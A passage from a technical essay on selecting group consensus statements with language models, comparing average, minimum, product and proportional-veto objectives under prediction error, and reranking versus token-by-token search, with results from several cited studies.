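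The second error is much smaller than the first. The choice under the product changes once the prediction for A exceeds 0.222, whereas the choice under the minimum changes only with an error of more than 0.15. Under the average, the error must be more than 0.35. No error in the fifth participant's score for A can change that choice, since A would still have the highest average if the score were zero.

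The product's choice changes so easily here because A and C are nearly tied under it. Wrongly choosing A instead of C lowers the true product by only 10%, but it lowers the fifth participant's approval from 0.45 to 0.20.

An error of 0.03 in one participant's score moves the average of five by 0.006, whichever participant it affects. The same error moves the product by 15% if the participant is at 0.20, but by only 3% if the participant is at 0.90. It moves the minimum by the full 0.03 if it affects the lowest score, and usually not at all otherwise. The product and the minimum are therefore most sensitive to errors in the predictions for the least satisfied participants, whose opinions may also be unusual and hard to predict.

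If no prediction is off by more than 0.10, the statement with the highest predicted average has a true average at most 0.20 below the best available, because the model can overrate the winner by 0.10 and underrate the best statement by 0.10. The same bound holds for the minimum. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) proves a similar but more elaborate guarantee for choosing a set of statements that represents a population. That guarantee weakens gradually as the prediction error grows, and the procedure can be run without knowing how large the error is. The product has no comparable bound in proportional terms, because an error of 0.10 can halve a factor of 0.20 and reduce a factor of 0.10 to zero.

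### Why the lowest of several predictions is too low

Typical prediction errors affect the average and the minimum differently, even though worst-case bounds make the two look equally safe. Suppose all $n$ participants have the same true approval of a statement, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The errors partly cancel in the average, so its error has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The minimum is the prediction with the most negative error. In a group of five, it is too high only if all five errors are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 32.

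| Summary of the predictions | Group size | Too low by | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 0 | 0.45σ |
| Minimum | 5 | 1.16σ | 0.67σ |
| Mean of the lowest two | 5 | 0.83σ | 0.55σ |
| Second lowest | 5 | 0.50σ | 0.56σ |
| Average | 50 | 0 | 0.14σ |
| Minimum | 50 | 2.25σ | 0.46σ |

The bias in the predicted minimum can change the ranking because it varies between statements. It is largest when several participants are close to the lowest approval. Everyone's approval of B is 0.60, so with $\sigma = 0.10$ its predicted minimum is 0.48 on average. For C, the fifth participant's approval is 0.30 below anybody else's and is nearly always the lowest in the predictions too, so the predicted minimum stays at about 0.45. B's true lead of 0.15 shrinks to less than 0.04, and at $\sigma = 0.15$ it disappears. Prediction errors therefore put statements that please everyone equally at a disadvantage,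 although an egalitarian objective is supposed to favour them.

The product doesn't have this bias, because its expected value equals the true product when errors are independent and average zero. But with $\sigma = 0.10$, the standard deviation of A's product is 56% of its true value and that of C's is 35%, while their true values differ by 11%. By a rough calculation that leaves out the effect of the ends of the scale, the product and the minimum would each pick the wrong statement out of the three about four times in ten, and the average about one time in seven.

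In a large assembly, so many people are near the bottom of the scale that the exact minimum is not very informative. Armstrong and Mattei prove this for a model in which each person's utilities are independent random draws. As the number of voters grows, the lowest utility of an option depends almost entirely on how many people rank it last, and the veto rule, which picks the option with the fewest last places, is the only rule of its type that remains optimal for the minimum. An organiser of a large consultation could count predicted last places instead of using the single lowest prediction, since one mistaken prediction can change a draft's count by at most one.

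All these figures assume independent errors, which is optimistic. A misleading opinion can distort all 16 of a participant's scores in the same direction. Such an error acts like an offset, which doesn't affect which draft has the highest average but can change which has the highest minimum. An error shared by all participants for one draft, for example because the model overrates long texts, affects every objective, and a larger group doesn't reduce it.

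### Why choosing from many drafts adds to the error

The highest predicted score among a set of drafts is usually too high, partly by chance. If 16 drafts are equally good and their predicted averages for a group of five have a spread of 0.45σ, the highest will be about 0.79σ too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. When the drafts are equally good, it doesn't make the choice worse, but it does overstate how much the group will approve of the chosen draft.

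When the drafts differ, selection favours those with the least certain scores. Suppose one of 16 drafts is like B and the other 15 are like C, with $\sigma = 0.10$. The predicted minimum of each C-like draft depends on a single participant's score, and the highest of the 15 will typically be about 0.61. The B-like draft's predicted minimum is about 0.48. Selecting by predicted minimum will therefore rarely choose the B-like draft, although its true minimum is 0.60 and that of the C-like drafts is 0.45. More drafts make this worse, since each C-like draft is another chance for an error that raises the predicted minimum.

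The average has the same problem to a lesser degree. With one draft like A and 15 like C, the most overestimated C-like draft has a predicted average of about 0.79, just above A's true average of 0.78, so choosing by the predicted average would miss the best draft about half the time.

One correction that takes little computation is to score the top few drafts again with a second, separately trained approval model and choose by the new scores. Some drafts may have made the shortlist because the first model overestimated their approval, and the new scores don't carry over those errors unless both models make the same mistakes. Choosing the highest new score reintroduces some bias toward overestimated drafts, but much less when choosing among three drafts than among 16.

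### Rules that limit one participant's influence

Several rules take a low score into account without letting it decide everything. The table shows what each rule picks from the original list of A, B and C, and from the later list, where the fifth participant rejects all three and the empty statement is available. The middle column gives the smallest error in one prediction that would change the rule's choice from the original list.

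| Rule | Original choice | Smallest error that changes it | Choice with the dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A | 0.35 | A |
| Product | C | 0.02 | A |
| α = 2 | C | 0.13 | Empty |
| α = 2 after adding 0.5 to every approval | C | 0.02 | A |
| Minimum | B | 0.15 | Empty |
| Mean of the lowest two | B and C tie | Any | A |
| Second lowest | A | 0.15 | A |
| Floor of 0.40, then average | C | 0.05 | None passes |

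Even a moderate inequality aversion can let one person's low approval decide the choice. At $\alpha = 2$, a statement's score can never exceed $n$ times its lowest approval, which is 0.25 for a group of five with someone at 0.05. The empty statement scores 0.30, so it wins however enthusiastic the other four are about A. The choice switches from A to the empty statement at an $\alpha$ of about 1.6. When $\alpha$ is below 1, one person can lower the score by only a limited amount, even if their approval is zero. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a group of five with four people at the same level and one at zero still scores 64% of that level.

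Giving doubtful predictions less weight may not change the choice when $\alpha$ is very high. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the same family of objectives to decide whose preferences a training set should record more accurately. They show that when inequality aversion is strong enough and a single allocation has the highest minimum, that allocation wins whatever positive weights people are given. They also add 0.5 to every utility before applying the formula. With $\alpha = 2$, the same addition selects C on the original list and A with the dissenter, as the product does. But it does so by lowering the effective inequality aversion, which makes A and C almost as hard to separate as they are under the product.

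Averaging the lowest few scores makes the result depend on more than one prediction. With the dissenter, A's lowest two approvals are 0.05 and 0.90, which average 0.475, so A easily beats the empty statement. But a gain in the next-lowest participant's approval now offsets an equal loss in the dissenter's. A statement with approvals of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1 scores 0.50 and beats one that all five participants approve at 0.49. In larger groups, a designer can average the lowest tenth, as Ding and colleagues do to measure how well their method serves the people it represents worst.

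A low quantile, such as the second-lowest approval, ignores the lowest score. *Generative Social Choice*, by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, uses a general version, asking a language model for the statement with the highest $r$-th highest utility in a group. If $r$ equals the size of the group, this is the minimum, which the paper describes as finding a "lowest common denominator". With a small $r$, the statement may suit only a narrow coalition. In a group of five, the second-lowest approval protects against any one mistaken low score, but it also lets the group ignore any one person completely. It picks A in the original case and would still do so if the fifth participant found A abhorrent. *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions*, a 2025 paper on choosing a location along a line, adds a warning about misreporting. Even when the rule may ignore a set number of outliers, a deterministic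 rule that gives nobody a reason to lie can guarantee only that the largest distance to any remaining person is at most twice the smallest achievable.

The median goes further, because in a group of five it stays the same however low the two lowest ratings fall. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with each group's median rating, because it is less sensitive to outliers in small groups, and reached the same conclusions. The median is a sensible check on experimental results, but using it to choose statements would leave most minorities without protection.

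A floor followed by the average, the rule that fits statements beginning with "we", protects everyone only up to a stated level. However, a small prediction error can rule out a draft. C's lowest approval is 0.45, so an error of slightly more than 0.05 is enough to put it below a floor of 0.40. The risk grows with the number of participants. If five people are all truly at 0.60, the floor is 0.50 and $\sigma$ is 0.10, there is a 58% chance that at least one prediction falls below the floor. With 50 people, this is nearly certain. A floor on predicted approvals therefore suits small groups with accurate predictions. In other cases, a prediction below the floor is better used as a reason to ask people than as a reason to discard the draft.

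### Taking the minimum or product over opinion groups

Online platforms that handle thousands of participants usually compare opinion groups instead of individuals. Polis, which Taiwan used when making its ridesharing rules, groups participants by how they vote on each other's comments. Remesh, which the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, typically uses predefined groups. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes Polis as multiplying the groups' approval rates and Remesh as taking the lowest. Both look for bridging comments, which are comments approved by people who usually disagree.

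Averaging within a group cancels some of the prediction errors. If the errors for 25 members are independent, the error in the group's average predicted approval is a fifth as large as the error for one person. One wrong prediction or one member who rejects everything hardly changes the group's average.

Polis also adjusts for small numbers of votes. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, it estimates a group's approval rate as the number of agreements plus 1, divided by the number of votes plus 2. A group of $g$ people gets $(g+1)/(g+2)$ if they all agree and $1/(g+2)$ if they all disagree. Switching from unanimous disagreement to unanimous agreement therefore multiplies a comment's score by $g+1$, which is 2 for a single person, 11 for a group of ten and 101 for a group of a hundred. One person has little power to lower a comment's score, but a small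 united group can still keep it low, as the designers intended.

The minimum and the product of group approval rates are highest for different patterns of support. Blair and colleagues consider 100 voters in groups of 70 and 30, and a comment that 60 of the voters approve of. The minimum is highest when 60% of each group approves, which is 42 people in the larger group and 18 in the smaller one. The product is highest when 30 people in each group approve, which gives $\tfrac{3}{7} \times 1 \approx 0.43$, compared with $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ for the even split. So the product can favour a comment that most of the larger group doesn't approve of.

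The choice depends on how people are grouped. If the fifth participant forms one group and the other four form another, both formulas pick B on the original list, and both pick the empty statement when that participant rejects A, B and C. If the fifth participant shares a group with the third and fourth, both formulas pick A whether or not the fifth rejects all three statements. These results use mean predicted approvals, without the Polis adjustment. An organiser can keep a dissenter from changing the choice by putting them in a larger group, without deleting anything.

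Blair and colleagues tested Polis's method on approval votes from the 2007 French presidential election. The centrist François Bayrou was approved by 47% of voters, spread across the political spectrum, but the method ranked him 11th of 12 because of the clusters it happened to form. The method was also unstable when votes were missing. In simulations of how Polis chooses which comments to show, rankings based on few votes were negatively correlated with the ranking from the full data. This matters in practice because the median Polis conversation in a public archive contains only 15.5% of the possible votes.

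The remedy is to use many divisions instead of one. To score a comment, the method goes through every other comment, splits the voters into those who approve it and those who don't, and calculates how well the scored comment does on both sides. It then averages over all the splits. A person who is alone on one side of a split will usually share a side with other people in other splits. The method ranked Bayrou first and was much more stable when votes were missing. The same calculation would work on predicted approvals, with the drafts defining the splits, but 16 similar drafts from one language model may miss some important divisions in the group.

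Group scores can also hide a lack of support. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, a 2025 critique, objects that a statement can count as bridging without representing the whole population. Suppose one statement has 35% approval in each of two equal groups, and another has 90% in one and 30% in the other. Ranking by the lowest group approval rate favours the first, even though about two-thirds of each group do not support it. A platform may also fill in missing votes with predictions, as *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, a 2023 description of Remesh, explains. If the model is wrong about a whole group, averaging within that group can't remove the error.

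### The proportional veto core

A rule can also give objectors power in proportion to their number without first sorting them into groups. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this in systems like the Habermas Machine by using the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The paper argues that the Habermas Machine's own voting method, the Schulze rule, readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority.

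Suppose there are $n$ participants and $m$ drafts. A coalition of $t$ participants blocks a draft if there is a set of $s$ other drafts that every member of the coalition prefers to it, and

$$\frac{s}{m} > 1 - \frac{t}{n}.$$

The core is the set of drafts that no coalition blocks. For example, a coalition of 30% of the participants can block a draft if they all prefer more than 70% of the drafts to it. The requirements for five participants and 16 drafts are as follows.

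| Objectors | Drafts they must all prefer to the one they block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 |

One participant can block only their three least favourite drafts, so someone who rejects all 16 can rule out the worst but can't force the group to adopt an empty statement. Two people with the same objections can block six drafts, which gives a shared objection more weight than an isolated one. A single mistaken prediction also has a limited effect. At worst, it makes one participant veto the wrong draft or helps a coalition that already has other members. Because the rule uses only rankings, it isn't affected when one participant's predicted scores run higher or lower overall than another's.

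Participants can find a draft in the core by taking turns removing their least favourite of the remaining drafts. With five people and 16 drafts, each person removes three and one is left. To block that last draft, a coalition of $t$ people would need more than $16 - 3.2t$ drafts that all of them prefer to it. The coalition's members removed $3t$ drafts, and each member liked the last draft better than the three they removed. That leaves at most $15 - 3t$ drafts that they could all prefer, which is never more than $16 - 3.2t$ for a coalition of up to five people, so no coalition can block the last draft. The order of turns can affect which draft is left. A variant called Veto-By-Consumption, in which everyone uses up their veto power at the same time, treats participants alike.

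A single participant can veto a draft only when there are more drafts than participants. With three drafts and five participants, the lone dissenter has no veto. The other four all prefer A, which is enough to block B and C, so A is the only draft in the core. In the Habermas Machine's final vote, people rank four drafts, so no individual in a group of five would have a veto.

One extra near-copy from the language model can also change the outcome. Suppose the 16 drafts include several versions each of A, B and C, and everyone agrees on which version of each is best. If three are versions of A, the fifth participant can block all three, and the core contains only the best version of C. If four are versions of A, the fifth participant can't block the best of them, the other four participants can block every version of C, and the core contains only that version of A. Chooi and colleagues accept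 this dependence on the mix of drafts because it lets a minority block rare, offensive ones. If a model writes 99 neutral statements and one insult, the people insulted can veto the insult even if a slight majority prefers it. They add that the drafts must come from a source that participants broadly accept, which is hard to satisfy when one company's model writes them all.

Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on simulated voters. For each of six topics, a language model played 100 people, writing one statement for each person and ranking all 100 statements on that person's behalf. The researchers gave each voting rule only 20 voters and 20 statements. A coalition can block the winning statement if it prefers a large enough share of the statements to it. The researchers measured how far the winner was from the core of the full population by how much that required share would have to rise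 before no coalition could block the winner.

| Rule | Distance from the core on abortion | Distance on healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Veto-By-Consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0158 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.0082 |

Schulze's distance is roughly ten times that of Veto-By-Consumption, but is still only about 1% on the most divisive topic. The Borda count, which gives a statement points for every statement ranked below it, has a smaller distance than Schulze. These figures measure how often ordinary rules respect proportional vetoes among simulated people, not whether real participants would find the winners fairer.

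If the core contains several drafts, the group still has to choose one. Chooi and colleagues suggest the draft with the highest Borda score. A designer who trusts the predicted approvals could instead choose the draft with the highest average. The vetoes would then limit how badly the group can treat a minority, and the average would decide among the drafts in the core.

### Deciding whether a low score is dissent or error

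Dissent is too common to assume that a low score is an error. When Bakker and colleagues asked groups of five about a plain position before any discussion, at least one member disagreed with the others in 50.6% of rounds. When the system drafted statements from only three or four of the five opinions, the people it left out also agreed less with the result, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, though they rated its quality about the same. That experiment left people out of the drafting, not the scoring, but it is still a reason to investigate a suspicious score before removing it.

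1. Find out whether the score matters. Using ratings that the approval model has not seen, estimate how large its errors usually are for people with similar opinions. Then move the doubtful score up and down by that amount. In the original example, changing the fifth participant's approval of A by 0.10 in either direction leaves the average's choice at A and the minimum's at B, so a group that uses either one can move on. Under the product, the choice changes at 0.222, and the group needs to know more.

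2. Test the model on texts for which the answer is known. Give it the participant's own opinion as if it were a candidate statement. If the predicted approval is low, the model has misread this person or has put all their scores too low. The restated question that DeepMind's participants rated at the start gives a second test. A pass doesn't prove that the score for a subtle compromise is right.

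3. Predict the approval again with other models and with the draft reworded. Ding and colleagues compare a model's prediction $p$ with the mean prediction $q$ of three other models, and estimate the expected squared error as $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. If the first model predicts 0.05 and the others average 0.60, the result is 0.54. If the others also average 0.05, it is 0.05. The first case deserves attention much more urgently. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it appears, because they may share the same blind spots about unusual opinions.

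4. Read the opinion next to the draft. If the participant wrote that speed limits should fall everywhere and the draft calls current limits appropriate, the low score is probably dissent. If the opinion is two vague sentences, or makes a point the draft doesn't address, reading won't settle it.

5. Ask the participant to rate the leading draft and the runner-up. This is the only step that can settle the matter, although some people may exaggerate their objections to gain influence. It needn't involve everyone on every draft. In Ding and colleagues' simulations, which gave priority to a chosen group and to people whom the models predicted poorly, replacing 20% of AI-generated preference labels with true ones closed 75–86% of the average gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, a 2025 project with Israeli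 and Palestinian peacebuilders, likewise ranked responses partly by inferred votes and then took the resulting statements back to the participants.

If the participant confirms the low score, it is dissent, even if their written opinion suggested otherwise. If they would accept the draft, the organisers should correct the score, apply the objective again and check the scores of other participants who wrote similar opinions. If nobody can reach the participant, the organisers should keep the score, and the group should not describe its statement as unanimous.

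Checking only the low scores misses predictions that are too high. A participant with a predicted approval of 0.70 may reject the winning draft, and choosing the winner from many drafts makes such overestimates more likely. This is another reason to ask every member about the winner before the group adopts it. The organisers should also decide, before they see any scores, how large a discrepancy they will question. Otherwise they may question only the low scores that count against a draft they like.

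## Selecting and searching for a statement under each objective

Accurate predictions are of little use if none of the drafts is a good compromise. A developer who cannot retrain the drafting model can still sample more drafts from it or steer it as it writes. If no single statement suits everyone, the group can also choose at random among several.

### Reranking complete drafts

Reranking applies the objective last, so a developer can use one table of predictions to find the winners under the average, the minimum and the product, and show all three to the group. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* explains that DeepMind chose not to filter its training statements by agreement so that reranking would have drafts with a range of stances to choose from.

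The Habermas Machine reranks on a larger scale than the 2022 system, using what Tessler and colleagues call a simulated election. Chooi and colleagues write that the system draws 16 drafts, keeps the one that wins the simulated vote, and repeats this until it has four winners for the real participants to rank. This takes 64 drafts and, for a group of five, 320 predictions.

Reranking is fairly quick because a computer can write all the drafts at the same time. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for a model with two billion parameters on a single graphics processor. Writing 16 responses and keeping the best took 1.0 second per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 0.32 seconds for writing one.

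The main limit is that the objective can select only from the drafts on the list. Suppose each draft the model writes has a 5% chance of being acceptable to a lone dissenter. A list of 16 then has a $1-0.95^{16} \approx 56\%$ chance of containing at least one acceptable draft, and raising that chance to 95% takes 59 drafts. If the dissenter would accept only 1% of drafts, the chance with 16 is 15%, and reaching 95% takes 299.

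When the list contains a good draft, the system still has to identify it. For the proportional veto core, Chooi and colleagues prove that about 30 random drafts are enough to be 95% sure that one of them is within 0.1 of the core, but their guarantee of picking such a draft with the same certainty requires nearly 11,000. The guarantee covers the hardest cases, such as two equal camps and two statements that the model writes almost equally often. In their simulations, 20 drafts were usually enough.

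Another way around the limit is to have a language model write the compromise. Chooi and colleagues tried this with simulated voters, giving the model different amounts of information. The table shows how far the resulting statements on abortion were from the core (lower is better).

| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Select from 20 drafts by Veto-By-Consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
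| Write a new statement, knowing only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Write one after reading the 20 drafts | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Write one after reading the drafts and 20 voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Write one after reading descriptions of the 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Pick a draft at random | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

With mixed voters, the new statements were nearly as good as the selected one. With conservative voters, three of the four ways of writing a new statement did worse than picking a draft at random. Chooi and colleagues had expected this problem because developers train language models to suit the general population. Selection adapted to this unusual group because it used the group's own rankings. On abortion, new statements did worst with conservative voters, and the gaps on the other five topics were much smaller.

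### When more drafts make the choice worse

A longer list also gives the approval model more chances to be wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on every method that uses imperfect scores to select from a fixed model's output. Suppose the drafting model writes the best kind of statement with probability $p$, where $p$ is at most 1 in 16, and the scores have a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on typical drafts. In the worst case, the true score of the chosen statement falls short of the best by at least

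$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4\sqrt{p}}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.10 and $p$ is 1 in 100, the shortfall is 0.25 no matter how many drafts the system draws. This is because errors on a rare kind of statement hardly affect the overall error. A model that is wrong by a full point on 1% of drafts and exactly right on the rest has a root-mean-square error of only 0.10. A compromise that a lone dissenter would accept may well be this kind of rare draft.

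Drawing too many drafts can also make the result worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the problem as a point beyond which the true score falls while the predicted score keeps rising. Huang and colleagues observed this on a set of school maths problems, where the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew. They propose an alternative that stops optimising the predicted score beyond a set level, and prove that extra drafts do not make it worse.

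Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-N more favorably. They argue that the size of a true score means little when people have only compared pairs of texts, so they measure success by how often the chosen text beats a typical one. By that standard, no method can do better than best-of-N with a well-chosen N, although too large an N still causes harm. The standard suits a group that only wants something better than an average draft, but it is less suitable under the egalitarian objective because it doesn't measure how much the worst-off participant gains.

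Neither analysis gives the number of drafts needed for a group statement. A developer could ask people to rate the drafts selected from lists of 4, 16 and 64, and use the list size beyond which ratings no longer improve. The best number of drafts is probably lower for the minimum than for the average, because the predicted minimum is less accurate.

### Writing the statement token by token

Blair and Larson bring the objective into the writing itself. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Blair and Larson represent each participant by the same model with a different prompt, which contains the question and that participant's opinion and asks for a statement reflecting only that opinion. If $\pi_i(s_{t-1}, a_t)$ is the probability that participant $i$'s version gives to token $a_t$ after the text $s_{t-1}$, then the participant's score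 for a statement of $\ell$ tokens is its log-likelihood,

$$U_i = \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log \pi_i(s_{t-1}, a_t).$$

The method assumes that people approve of statements that a model would be likely to generate on their behalf. It therefore does not require training an approval model on ratings, and it can score unfinished statements as well as finished ones.

In Blair and Larson's example, one participant wants solar power and the other nuclear power. The statement begins "We should" and continues in one or two steps. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives its total probability for each participant.

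| Continuation | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | **0.56** |
| invest in clean energy prioritising solar | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The first continuation has the highest probability for both participants, so all three objectives choose it.

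In harder cases, the choice can depend on whether the search uses probabilities or their logarithms. The minimum picks the same statement either way. Maximising the average logarithm is the same as maximising the product of the probabilities, so a search that looks utilitarian is a Nash search. Averaging the probabilities themselves is worse, because the probability of a whole statement is tiny and varies enormously, so the most favourable participant in effect decides. Suppose one statement has log-likelihoods of −40 and −60 for two participants, and another has −41 for both. The first has a 36% higher average probability, although it is nearly 180 million times less likely than the second for the participant at −60. Blair and Larson avoid this problem for single statements by maximising the minimum.

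They cannot examine every possible statement. With only two options for each of 50 tokens, there are already more than $10^{15}$. A version of the model that has read all the opinions therefore proposes a few likely tokens at each step, and one of two search methods chooses among them:

- Finite lookahead tries every continuation of up to four tokens, finds the one with the best score for the worst-off participant, adds only its first token to the text, and starts again from there.
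- Beam search keeps the four best unfinished statements, extends each with the proposed tokens, and keeps the best four of the results.

Finally, the model tidies up any repetitive or incomplete ending, so the published text may differ slightly from the one the search scored.

Both methods look ahead or keep alternatives because greedy search, which always adds the best next token, tends to produce vague statements. Suppose two participants disagree about how to continue "Speed limits should". The first gives "fall" a probability of 0.6, "stay" 0.1 and "be" 0.3. The second gives "fall" 0.1, "stay" 0.6 and "be" 0.3. Greedy search adds "be", which has the highest minimum probability, and perhaps arrives at "be sensible". If "sensible" has a probability of 0.2 for each participant, the whole path has a probability of 0.06 for both. If the search had looked further ahead, it might have found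 "fall near schools", where "near schools" has a probability of 0.5 for the first participant and 0.9 for the second. That path has probabilities of 0.30 and 0.09, so its minimum is higher even though it starts with a controversial word.

Searching this way is less convenient than reranking. A beam of four for five participants and 50 tokens requires about 1,000 evaluations of next-token probabilities, and the tokens must be generated one after another. The developer also needs access to those probabilities. Since the objective affects the text from the first word, comparing objectives requires a separate search for each one.

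### Perplexity for the worst-off participant

Blair and Larson compared the methods on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, each with four or five participants. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 4 means the tokens were about as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely options. For each statement, they took the highest perplexity among the participants' versions of the model and averaged it over three runs.

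| Method | A golden age of democracy? | Closer ties to Europe? | Animals for food? | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 4 | 3.22 | 2.66 | 2.74 | **2.87** |
| Finite lookahead, depth 4 | 4.29 | 3.83 | 4.43 | 4.18 |
| Best of 4 drafts | 8.57 | 6.70 | 3.77 | 6.35 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 10.58 | 10.39 | 8.03 | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 17.18 | 15.71 | 14.18 | 15.69 |

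The prompted version used the Habermas Machine's procedure with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that also wrote the statements for the first three methods. Beam search did best on every question. Lookahead came second overall but did worse than the best of 4 drafts on the question about animals.

These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they appear, because Llama wrote the statements, guided the search and calculated the final scores. The search therefore maximised almost exactly the quantity that Blair and Larson used to judge it, while the Habermas Machine did not optimise for it. The Habermas Machine's original statements also came from a different model, Chinchilla, and Blair and Larson suggest that this may be why those statements had such high perplexity.

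The statements support that explanation. All five participants in the Europe discussion favoured close or closer ties. The original Habermas statement says that ties should be stronger and then repeats one participant's reasons almost word for word, while the beam search statement takes the same side in other words. Their perplexities are roughly 16 and 3 respectively, and disagreement with the position can hardly explain a gap that large.

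A statement can also have low perplexity even though it contradicts a participant. Asked whether this is a golden age of democracy, one participant wrote "Yes" and another "So yes", with some reservations. The beam search statement from the first run begins "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". Perplexity averages over all of the statement's roughly 45 tokens, so if the word "not" had a probability of 0.01 for a participant instead of 0.5, the perplexity of the whole statement would rise by only about 9%. The statement ends with a stock phrase calling on everyone to uphold the principles of democracy, and its predictable tokens lower the average.

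Blair and Larson tested whether likelihood is related to approval, using data from 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion and each rated five statements. Giving the model more of a person's opinion made its likelihoods match that person's ratings better, but even with the full opinion the correlation was "still somewhat low". In this test, they prompted the model to paraphrase the opinion, so the prompt differed slightly from the one used in the search. Nobody rated the statements that the search produced.

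They also checked whether a participant's profile affects the right words. In one sentence about gun purchases, they replaced "less strict" with "more strict" and measured how much a profile favouring stricter laws changed the model's preference at each token. The preference changed most at the replaced words, as a token-by-token search requires. But those few words must also outweigh dozens of neutral ones, and averaging over tokens makes this harder.

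The egalitarian objective also requires comparing participants, which is a problem when someone writes in an unusual style. Their version of the model may assign low probability to every ordinary statement. They would then count as the worst-off participant for a statement even if they agreed strongly with it, and the search would mostly favor statements that imitate their style.

### Results with other judges

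In a second set of experiments, reported in their appendix, Blair and Larson used a different small model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, to write the statements. Llama scored them as an outside judge. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also ranked the six methods' statements on behalf of each participant, and Blair and Larson recorded the worst rank each method received for any participant. The table averages these results over five questions with three runs each. Lower numbers are better in every column.

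| Method | Perplexity under Gemma | Perplexity under Llama | Worst rank from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | **3.33** |
| Best of 10 drafts | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Habermas Machine, 5 candidates | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |
| Finite lookahead, depth 3 | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |

Beam search still beat the best of 10 drafts when Gemma, the model that guided it, did the scoring, but it lost even to the best of 5 when Llama did.

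The search methods do worse under GPT-4.1's rankings. If four participants each ranked six statements at random, a statement's worst rank would average 5.2, and with three participants it would average 5.0. Beam search did about as well as chance. Lookahead did worse, and in every run it ranked fifth or sixth for at least one participant. Only reranking with 10 or 50 drafts was clearly better than chance. GPT-4.1 is only a stand-in for the participants, but the search did not optimise for its rankings.

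Choosing the best of 50 drafts worked best, although it used the same kind of perplexity as the search. This is probably because reranking chooses among texts the model generated normally, whereas a token-by-token search can assemble wording that scores well but reads badly. Most of the benefit came from the first few drafts. Perplexity under Gemma fell from 18.59 with one draft to 9.75 with 5 and 6.92 with 20. The slight rise to 7.43 with 50 must be chance, because adding drafts to a list can't worsen the best score on it. Differences of half a point elsewhere in these results may also be chance.

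A wider beam did not help either. When Blair and Larson compared four beam widths, the mean worst rank was 2.80 for a width of 4 and 3.93 for a width of 8, where 4 is last place. Perplexity under Gemma rose from 7.84 to 12.56, so the wider search did worse even on the measure it was meant to optimize. Blair and Larson attribute this to discarding unfinished statements based on their scores so far. An opening that everyone finds likely may have no good ending, and a wide beam can fill up with such openings.

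Son and colleagues instead score unfinished text with a separate model, trained to predict the final score from the beginning of a response. Their system generates 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each, predicts the final scores each would lead to, and keeps the block that most helps the lowest-scoring criterion. One parameter controls how strongly the system focuses on that criterion, much as inequality aversion controls the focus on the least satisfied participants. If each block is a complete response, the method becomes reranking by the lowest score, which *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment* also tested.

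Son and colleagues' main experiment scored responses on helpfulness and harmlessness rather than on different people's approval. A response won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower score of the unmodified model's response. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as judge, responses won 59.1% of the time when the method concentrated on the worst criterion and 57.6% when it weighted the criteria equally. The test used about a thousand prompts, so a gap this small could be due to chance. Writing in blocks took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, more than three times as long as reranking 16 complete responses.

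Blair and Larson also ran their method once on 41 residents' opinions about improving Bowling Green, a city in Kentucky, and the surrounding county. Beam search reached a worst-participant perplexity of 3.29, compared with 6.17 for the best of 4 drafts and 14.08 for the prompted Habermas Machine. The beam search statement calls for affordable housing, better public transport, mental health services, better roads and a welcoming community. Few residents would object, but it doesn't rank these goals or specify who would pay for them.

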